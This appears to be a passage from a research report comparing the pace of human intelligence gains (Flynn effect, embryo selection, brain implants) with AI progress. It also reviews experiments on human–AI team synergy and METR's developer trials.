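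A later meta-analysis, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, covers 1909 to 2025 and splits intelligence into more than 30 abilities. It combines over 3,000 score changes from more than two million people. Depending on the ability, the trend ranges from a loss of 1.1 points per decade to a gain of 3.0. The analysis found that many tests had not measured quite the same thing over time, which limits what can be concluded from the differences.

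### Norway's rise and fall

Norway has unusually good data because its armed forces test nearly all young men. According to Reason, the average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Both the rise and the fall were about two points per decade.

One proposed genetic explanation for the fall was that less able parents were having more children, and that better schools and health had hidden the effect until those improvements ran out. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) tested this by matching the test scores of men born between 1962 and 1991 to family records and checking whether the national trend also appeared among brothers. If the explanation were right, scores would fall from one generation of families to the next, but younger brothers would not score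 lower than older ones, since full siblings draw their genes from the same two parents.

Norwegian IQ scores rose and then fell within families as well as between them, though how closely the two trends match depends on the method. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) describes two methods. The first, a simple comparison that allowed for birth order, found a considerably smaller fall within families than between them. The second used families whose first two children were boys and also corrected for three things: the tendency of a top scorer's brother to score closer to the average, changes over time in how parents treat younger children, and missing scores. More men had missing scores towards the end of the period, and their brothers tended to score low, so the raw averages had understated the decline. With these corrections, the trends within and between families matched.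 Less able men were also having fewer children than other men, not more.

This is strong evidence against a genetic cause, and also against any cause that differs between families but not within them. The comparison does not show what in the environment changed. It also can't distinguish a decline in reasoning from an outdated test, which would lower a younger brother's score as well.

### Newer evidence from other countries

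*Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reviews similar reversals in Denmark, where scores began to fall in the early 2000s, and in Finland, where they fell after 1997.

The steepest recent decline comes from Germany. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, used results from 19,474 pupils aged about 15, who had 14 minutes to complete 16 sequences of geometric figures. Scores fell by the equivalent of 4.7 to 5.2 IQ points per decade. (The calculation counts 2012 to 2022 as eleven years. Over ten years, the loss is 5.1 to 5.7 points.)

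Most of the fall came between 2012 and 2018, when the test also moved from paper to computer. Oberleiter and colleagues checked that the questions had kept their relative difficulty, and concluded that ability itself had declined. Their check could detect a change that affected some questions more than others, but not one that made every question harder by about the same amount, as reading figures on a screen might. The decline from 2018 to 2022, when both groups used computers, was about one point.

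Older Europeans have improved on some cognitive tests. *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations* (Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig, 2026) compared 128,610 people aged 50 and over in 22 countries between 2005 and 2022, counting each person once. Those tested later named more animals in a minute, a gain equivalent to about seven IQ points, and remembered more words from a list, but their arithmetic barely changed. The gains shrank substantially after the researchers accounted for age and education, so much of the improvement may reflect longer schooling. The paper also cites American results in which most abilities stagnated or declined while mental rotation of three-dimensional objects improved.

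These studies cover different ages, tests and periods. They rule out a steady rise of three points per decade everywhere, but they don't establish a worldwide decline.

### Whether people became more intelligent

The Flynn effect implies that the average person in 1909 had an IQ of about 71 by 2013 standards, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes the average person was that impaired, so at least part of the gain in scores must reflect something narrower than general intelligence.

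Psychologists infer general ability, or g, from the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger score gains on tests less closely related to g, whereas a rise in g should have produced the largest gains on the tests most closely related to it. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria also rose from 2005 to 2018, while the correlations between abilities weakened.

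Researchers have not settled whether rising test scores reflect a rise in general intelligence, or g. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g*, note that earlier studies contradict one another, and that changes in the correlations between tests do not translate directly into changes in average g. They analysed 11 subtests taken by 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, between 1957 and 1999, and followed most of the children for years. Gains on the subtests were not strictly proportional to their relation to g. Nonverbal subtests improved more than a rise in g would predict, and verbal ones less. But nonverbal IQ rose more than verbal IQ only when they compared editions of the test. When they compared children by year of birth, verbal IQ rose slightly more.

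Norway's conscript test also raises doubts about the decline. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) examined the test's three parts, which have not changed since 1954. Scores rose until 1993 mostly because conscripts got better at figure puzzles, and later fell mainly because they did worse on word comprehension and arithmetic. The paper found that neither the rise nor the fall reflected a change in general ability. One explanation cited in the Nordic review is that the vocabulary had become outdated and young men had come to rely on digital tools for calculation.

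Familiarity with tests can't explain all of the rise in IQ scores. Guessing on multiple-choice questions has raised scores, but Pietschnig and Voracek found gains from before such tests were common, and on knowledge tests that leave little room for guessing. More schooling probably helped, but scores also rose among children too young for school, and schooling is a poor explanation for the large gains in fluid reasoning. Scores rose slowly during the Second World War, which is consistent with better nutrition and less disease being causes. Growing wealth was associated with larger gains on every kind of test except tests of fluid reasoning. Most of these causes can raise scores only so far, because further improvements bring smaller gains once a country feeds its children, treats their infections and keeps them in school until 18.

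### Adults' reading and arithmetic

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, measures practical skills instead of IQ. Its Survey of Adult Skills tests how well people aged 16 to 65 use the kind of written and numerical information they meet in daily life. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares results from 2022–23 with those from an earlier round, usually 11 years before, in 27 countries and economies.

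| Skill | Improved | No significant change | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literacy | 2 | 14 | 11 |
| Numeracy | 8 | 12 | 7 |

Finland's average literacy score rose the most, by 15 points on a 500-point scale, while Lithuania's fell by 28 and Korea's by 23. Poland's fall of 31 is less trustworthy, because many people there gave unusual patterns of answers. Aging and immigration usually explain only a small part of the declines. The newer round used tablets and more digital texts, but it repeated enough of the old questions to link the scales. Over about three decades, average literacy has changed by less than 20 points in every country with data except Poland and Sweden.

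The averages don't show that the literacy gap between the best and worst tenths of adults grew in 17 of the 27 places, mostly because the worst readers got worse. In numeracy, the share of high performers rose in 11 countries without any change in the share of low performers. Top performers matter more than the average for a forecast about research, and the survey shows little sign of decline among them. But its hardest questions are far easier than research, so it can't show whether the best scientists are getting better.

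### Skills after using AI

AI could change these trends by giving people better teaching or by letting them stop practising. In a trial reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a chatbot designed to give hints, or with neither. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the unaided group in practice, but 17% lower on an exam without AI. The hint-giving chatbot raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 194 physics students at Harvard learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than in class.

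Using AI can also reduce how much adults learn at work, as it did for the Turkish students. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%.

Experienced workers may lose skills after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,443 examinations done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the difference.

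The effect seems to depend on whether the tool leaves the thinking to the user, which is encouraging for teaching but less so for ordinary office use. These studies last from an hour to a few months and measure particular skills. They can show that a person who skips practice learns less, but not what happens to a generation that grows up with AI, since schools may adapt and people may put their effort into other skills. A change in the long-term trend would be hard to detect even with a very large trial. The Flynn effect is about 0.3 IQ points a year, or 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small with a single test.

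If people lost skills, those working without AI would fall further behind it, while human–AI teams might keep improving as long as the AI was available. But the teams would be worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and catching them may be much of what the person contributes.

### Using these figures in a forecast

The test scores put rough limits on how fast average unaided ability changes. The fastest sustained full-scale gain in Pietschnig and Voracek's data was 0.72 points a year, and the German decline was about 0.5. Even if the score changes entirely reflected changes in intelligence, a decade at either rate would move the average by less than half a standard deviation.

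METR's time horizons recently grew tenfold a year, while IQ scores historically rose by 0.3 points a year. The ratio of these rates has no meaning, because time horizons are measured in minutes of work and an IQ score is a rank within a population.

Suppose a machine stays at a level that beats 97.7% of people on some test, equivalent to an IQ of 130. If people gain three points over the next decade, the machine will still beat 96.4% of them. If they gain at the pace of the 1920s and early 1930s, it will beat 93.6%. Ordinary human improvement would therefore barely delay a machine that was improving quickly. These figures assume gains from changes in schooling, health and habits. They don't cover deliberate enhancement, such as embryo selection, or growth in the number of researchers.

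Comparing the two rates directly would require giving people and machines the same tasks over many years. METR could do this by hiring a new group of professionals every few years to do its old tasks without AI. If successive groups worked 2% faster per year, the human growth factor would be about 1.02, in the same unit as the machine's. METR would need to keep the groups equally experienced, because a change in who applied for the work could easily hide a trend that small.

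## Projections for raising human intelligence by biology and brain implants

Because schooling and health change test scores slowly, some writers want to raise intelligence by choosing or editing the genes of future children. Others expect people to connect their brains to computers and then improve as fast as the computers do.

### Choosing among embryos

An in vitro fertilization (IVF) clinic usually produces several embryos and transfers one to the womb. It can read each embryo's DNA from a few cells and compute a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Parents who want a more intelligent child can pick the embryo with the highest score.

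The expected gain over picking at random is the expected best of n draws times the spread of the score among siblings:

gain = E_n × 15 × √(r² × 0.5)

E_n is how far, on average, the best of n draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The 0.5 is there because having the same parents halves the genetic variance among siblings. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 IQ points.

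Published estimates differ mainly in the value of r². In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed that, with good genetic knowledge, the predictable differences in IQ among siblings would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, equivalent to an r² of 0.5. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then raise IQ by an average of 11.5 points. They still expected selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years.

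In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues used an existing genetic score that explained 4.3% of the variation in intelligence. They simulated embryos by pairing the genomes of 919 young Greek men at random. Choosing the embryo with the highest score raised expected IQ by about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the typical number in an IVF cycle. Even with a much better score, parents of average IQ choosing among ten embryos could expect a child with an IQ anywhere from 88 to 125, with a one-in-four chance of it being below average. To test the method without waiting for embryos to grow up, they applied it to height in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the top genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

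Polygenic scores also predict intelligence less accurately within families than between them, because part of their accuracy comes from picking up ancestry or upbringing, which siblings share. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016–2017, put the maximum gain from choosing among ten embryos at 9 IQ points, using estimates that common variants explain a third of the variation in intelligence. The essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gets a maximum of 6 points by using a study of siblings, in which common variants explained 14%. It compares this with the 8 points by which one person's IQ score typically changes when they retake a test a month later.

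Companies now claim more. One reports that its score has a correlation of about 0.45 with general ability among siblings, so it would explain 20% of the variation, and choosing among ten embryos would gain about 7 points. Measurement error accounts for much of the conflict between the 20% figure and a ceiling of 14%. In its larger sample, the company found a raw correlation of 0.36, equivalent to 13%, which it then corrected for the unreliability of a test lasting a few minutes. Noisy tests probably lowered the 14% figure too. The correction is reasonable because parents are selecting for ability, not for a score on a short test. But the company keeps its method for building the score secret, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

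The table applies the formula to each of these assumptions.

| Share of variation explained | Basis | Gain, best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3% | Score available in 2019 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 10% | Worked example | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 14% | Ceiling estimated from siblings | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 20% | Company's score, corrected for test error | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
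| 33% | Older ceiling | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Real gains would usually be smaller. Older women produce fewer embryos, and some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth. Carmi Lab adds that the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, and that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is linked to higher risks of anorexia and autism. Parents may also care about other traits, and selecting for several at once reduces the gain in each. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-testing company Herasight, discusses why most parents do not just choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

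If a tenth of parents achieved a five-point gain in their children's IQ, the next generation's average would rise by half a point. If all parents did so in every generation, at 28 years per generation, scores would rise 1.8 points per decade, slower than the usual pace of the Flynn effect. The effect on exceptional ability would be larger. Among children who gained five points on average, IQs above 145 would be nearly three times as common as in the general population, which matters if research depends on a few outstanding people.

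### Repeated selection and gene editing

Larger gains would require selecting more than once. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would take stem cells from the best embryo, grow them into eggs and sperm, combine these with eggs and sperm from other selected embryos, and select again from the resulting embryos. Several generations could pass in a laboratory before anyone was born. Shulman and Bostrom thought this technology could make "very large changes" possible if it worked in people.

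Iterated embryo selection depends on human eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* calls producing them the main technical obstacle, and cites a median forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that puts the first birth from such cells in the mid-2030s. A first birth would show that the cells can produce a child, but not that many rounds of selection are safe or that the gains accumulate.

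Ten rounds of selection would add 50 points if each added five, but each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs, unless new parents bring more in. The genetic score is also based on data from ordinary people, whose variants occur in ordinary combinations. Nobody knows whether the effects of thousands of favorable variants would still add up in one person, or what else those variants would change.

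Karavani and colleagues mention the births of babies from embryos edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to change a gene involved in HIV infection. No one has shown that an edit raises human intelligence, which is a much harder target because each variant has so little effect. If a typical edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 accurate edits in the same embryo. An editor also has to know which variant causes the effect, while a polygenic score can use a neighboring variant that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with the one that does.

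### The delay of a generation

A child born at the end of 2026 would start doing research between about 2047 and 2052, aged 20 to 25. If the forecast for eggs and sperm from stem cells is right and selection follows at once, the first children produced by iterated selection would start in the late 2050s or later. Both dates are later than the two decades in which MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity likely. A commenter on the forum post *New cause area* calls the delay the biggest logical hurdle for anyone who hopes that enhanced people will deal with the dangers of AI.

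Even an implausibly successful program would only briefly delay parity with a fast-improving machine. Suppose enhanced researchers raised the human level tenfold before machines caught up, and human growth was 4% a year. By the formula for the time to parity, the delay would be about one year for a machine that improves tenfold a year and about six years for one that improves 1.5-fold a year. Researchers who arrived after parity would not delay it.

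The most detailed reply is *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026). Reprogenetics is technology that lets parents make choices about their children's genes. In the essay, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI able to learn and improve itself so well that it would probably take over the world soon after its creation. The essay accepts that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, but denies that anyone should be more than 80% confident that it will.

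The essay's reason is that today's AI mostly reproduces skills that people have already demonstrated in writing, while people still learn from far fewer examples and are better at forming new concepts. The essay also argues that AI will not greatly speed up the research that matters most, because writing code was never what limited it. By late 2026 there was substantial evidence against this view, including the disproof of Erdős's conjecture and METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic. This evidence does not settle whether AI can learn as efficiently as people do, but it makes long timelines harder to defend.

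If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, there is a 28% chance that it will still not exist when a child born today turns 25. At 10% a year, the chance is 7%. The *FAQ* uses the same assumption to value faster progress. Suppose that enhanced people could make the world safe from AI after 50 years, and that extra funding cut this to 40. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived during those ten years:

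0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 5%

At 10% a year, the benefit is about 1%, which *FAQ* still considers well worth having because human extinction is at stake. This estimate depends on the yearly chance staying constant for 50 years. If it were 30% for the first ten years and 5% after that, the benefit would fall to about a quarter of a percentage point.

Another reply is that human enhancement could reduce the pressure to build AI by offering a visible alternative. Developers mostly justify AGI by the abundance it would bring, so the case for taking the risk would weaken if cleverer people could deliver much of that abundance. The *FAQ* guesses that this effect would not be very large, because many developers want money, power or status. It makes a better argument about a pause. If governments stopped AI development, they would need a way to use the time, and a generation of more capable researchers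 might find a lasting solution. The value of enhancement would then depend on people slowing AI down rather than keeping up with it. The commenter on *New cause area* instead suggests building safe AI first and letting it develop human enhancement faster than people could.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but no known method has good evidence behind it. According to the essay, such methods would also take decades to develop without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Each experiment on an adult brain would take months or years and provide a single result, whereas geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive. Adult brains are also much less flexible than children's.

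### Merging with machines

Some forecasters expect people to merge with AI, which would avoid both the delay and the small gains. If a brain were connected directly to a computer, every improvement in the computer would improve the combined mind. This idea is close to what Vinge called intelligence amplification. In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects tiny robots to link brains to computers in the 2030s and human intelligence to expand about a millionfold by 2045. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, that the merger had already started because phones and algorithms were steering what people did and felt. He counted both brain electrodes and a close friendship with a chatbot as possible forms of merging.

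Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly to make people "symbiotic with AI". He thinks the problem is bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a brain and a computer: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow."

A merged mind would improve quickly, but a shrinking share of it would be biological. If the biological part contributes a constant 1 unit of useful thought, while the machine part starts at 0.1 units and grows tenfold a year, the biological share falls from 91% to 50% after one year, 9% after two and 1% after three. Kurzweil accepts that the non-biological part will come to dominate but still regards the result as human. Chalmers would count it as AI. For the forecast to hold, the person must therefore be connected to the machine and also keep contributing something it lacks.

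Current implants mostly restore lost abilities. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes that record from neurons, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023), and its first patients used it to move a cursor. Other systems turn intended handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or intended speech at up to 62 words a minute. The speech rate is a large improvement for someone who cannot speak, but it is well under half the speed of an ordinary presentation. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, reports that recent systems can also reconstruct the meaning of language a person hears or imagines, which makes it harder to distinguish what users want to say from what they are only reading, imagining or deciding not to say.

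### Ten bits a second

The main scientific objection to Musk's plan is that fingers are not what makes people slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behavior carries only about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word and about one bit a character (English is so predictable that each letter adds little information), this comes to 10 bits a second.

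They found similar rates in very different activities.

| Activity | Bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| Memorizing binary digits | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorizing a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Memorizing a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

Blindfolded Rubik's Cube contests are the most useful case for judging implants because they separate looking from moving. A player first studies the cube, then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder memorized one in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second, while barely using the hands. The solving phase took about as long. This suggests that the hands were not the bottleneck, since looking should then have taken much less time than moving.

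Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would exchange information with a computer through a brain implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest using a telephone instead. They call the feeling of having far more thoughts than one can express the "Musk illusion". In their explanation, a person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to do them all at once. They expect machines not to be limited to this rate. Once people stop driving, they suggest, engineers could rebuild the roads for cars that process thousands of bits a second, and people would be too slow to use those roads safely.

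The figure of ten is rough, since the measurements range from 5 to 50. An implant that moved someone from typing speed to the top of that range would be useful, but it would provide a one-time fivefold increase in the flow of information. Even if this made people five times as productive, which is a generous assumption, a machine improving tenfold a year would match that gain in less than nine months.

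Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, disputes the limit in *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*. It counts 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, ten times a second, and gets 465 bits a second for movement alone. This calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely and deliberately chosen. But a knee's position largely predicts its position a tenth of a second later, so the true figure must be much lower. The company argues more convincingly that patients want to feel and control their own movements and would not be satisfied with giving a robot a few spoken commands. But restoring movement is a different aim from speeding up thought. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the company's own Matt Angle describes a consistent bottleneck of less than 50 bits a second.

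According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking might run much faster. Jiang notes that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain that never reaches the muscles. Jiang doubts that it is much faster, since brains evolved to control bodies and the rhythms of mammal brains have stayed nearly the same while brain volume grew several thousandfold.

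Even if an implant could read such a stream, the user would still have to choose which thoughts to send. Software can speed up communication by predicting the rest of a sentence from its first few words, but the better its predictions, the more of the message comes from the software. Uploading skills would be similarly difficult. Riding a bicycle depends on how a particular brain works with particular muscles, joints and balance organs, so a pattern of brain activity copied from a good cyclist would not fit another person's body. Jiang expects electrical stimulation, at best, to speed up practice.

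Information per second is also a poor measure of intelligence. A chess position might offer 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys at most 5 bits, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster. Although Zheng and Meister's limit is strong evidence against getting cleverer through a faster connection, it therefore does not rule out an implant that improved memory or judgement. Nobody has shown how to build such an implant. According to the *FAQ*, each tenfold increase in electrodes could take several years of research. Going from Neuralink's thousand electrodes to a million would take three such increases, and a million is still few compared with the brain's tens of billions of neurons.

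## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

People can already benefit from better AI by consulting it through a screen, without an implant. If that is enough for them to keep up with AI, a person working with an AI should do better than the same AI working alone. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on such teams, but most didn't include a test of the AI alone.

### What augmentation leaves out

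A human–AI team shows augmentation when it does better than the person alone, and synergy when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose a person scores 60 on a test and an AI scores 80. If the person copies every answer from the AI, the team scores 80, which is 20 points of augmentation and no synergy. If next year's AI scores 90, augmentation rises to 30 points, although the person still contributes nothing.

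Augmentation therefore shows that AI helps people, but it can grow every year whether people are keeping up with the AI or are no longer needed. Only synergy shows that people still add something to the AI. Measuring it requires an AI-alone arm, in which the AI does the same tasks without help. Augmentation is still the right measure where the law or medical ethics requires a person to decide, because the AI can't be used alone there.

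### Teams against their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and teams of both. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

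| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

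On average, AI helped people, but the stronger of the two did better alone than the two did together. The result depended heavily on which was stronger, as teams did better than the person alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

Comparing a team with its better member puts the team at a slight disadvantage. When the two members are nearly equal, luck partly decides which scores higher, and the winner's score is then a little inflated. But teams still gained where people were stronger than AI, even though the same disadvantage applied, so it is unlikely to explain the teams' losses elsewhere. Selective publication is also an unlikely explanation, because journals would presumably favor experiments in which teams succeeded.

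More seriously, the experiments mostly tested one way of working together. In over 95% of the systems, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. They averaged +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The results for creative work are also uncertain, since they come from only 34 comparisons. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives summarizing social media posts as an example of a task where teams often did better than either the person or the AI alone.

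### Knowing when to overrule the AI

When an AI suggests an answer and a person decides, the person can improve on the AI's score only by rejecting its wrong answers, and lowers the score by rejecting right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows both outcomes, in which an AI that was 73% accurate helped people to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds in photographs. On their own, people were worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews but better at identifying birds.

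Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the person's, and suppose that their errors are independent. Among the cases where exactly one of them is right, the AI is the right one in a share

s = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

Someone who always sides with the AI picks correctly in that share of cases, so a person has to pick correctly more often to beat the AI. The last row of the table estimates how often people picked correctly, assuming that a team is right whenever both members would have been right alone and wrong whenever neither would.

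| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Team | 69% | 90% |
| Correct picks from always trusting the stronger member | 69% | 61% |
| Correct picks by the team | 60% | 86% |

With the hotel reviews, people picked the right side more often than chance, but less often than if they had always trusted the AI. With the birds they picked well, and the team scored nine points higher than the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. These figures fit that explanation, though the errors may not be independent.

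People trust AI both too little and too much. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it in only 35% to 47% of cases after seeing the AI's advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning.

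### Practice with feedback

Learning when to trust an AI takes practice, and most participants had little. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical participant did about 30 tasks in a single session, with no practice beforehand and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback.

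Studies with feedback averaged +0.12 for synergy and those without averaged −0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger in studies where the AI also explained its answers, which averaged +0.30 with feedback (interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without (−0.48 to −0.11). An explanation may persuade people even when the answer is wrong, so they need to find out how often explanations mislead them.

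This is a plausible reason to think the 2024 average understates what teams can do, but the evidence is thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 results, and no study had randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow people from task to task, participants learned to agree with the AI when it was the better performer. That would bring a team up to the AI's level, removing the loss but creating no synergy. Many jobs, such as that of the intelligence analysts in Sotala's review, also provide poor feedback.

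### Newer models

The 2024 meta-analysis covers mostly older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats it for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

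The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because the other 397 or so did not test the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. The results therefore don't show that synergy has declined since 2023, when the average was −0.23, and the difference is within the range of chance anyway. But almost none of the studies were in the earlier set, so the new result is good evidence that the earlier loss was not limited to one generation of AI. Teams did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, although the experiments differed in many other ways too.

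Some experiments with language models did find synergy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, given first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people who worked with GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored only 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points. The paper calls this gain over the person alone synergy, while this report calls it augmentation, but the Llama result meets both definitions because people alone outscored the model. People improved even on questions the AI could not answer alone, so they can't simply have been copying.

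Riedl and Weidmann think conversation makes the difference. They applied the same method to 1,621 people who had received an AI's answer with an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people working alone. Follow-up questions may also have helped by giving the model more chances to work through a problem, which reasoning models now do without prompting. Both models date from 2024, and a newer one would make far fewer mistakes for people to catch.

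Synergy may also be easier to achieve when nobody has to judge the AI's advice. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports synergy in a game where people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took turns guessing a hidden word. The players did not know that some earlier guesses came from an AI. The experiment also included games that the AI played alone.

### Software developers

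METR's trials of software developers, among the best-known experiments on AI at work, compare people working with and without AI but don't test AI alone. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026), which is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

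The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | Ten from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

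Neither of the later results is clearly different from zero, but both probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

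Only indirect estimates exist for 2026. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

Neither trial tested AI alone, so they can't show whether developers still add anything to what AI can do alone. The data show time saved both when a developer hands a whole task to an agent and when the developer works closely with it. To distinguish these cases, METR could give the same tasks to an agent alone and ask the projects' maintainers whether they would accept its work.

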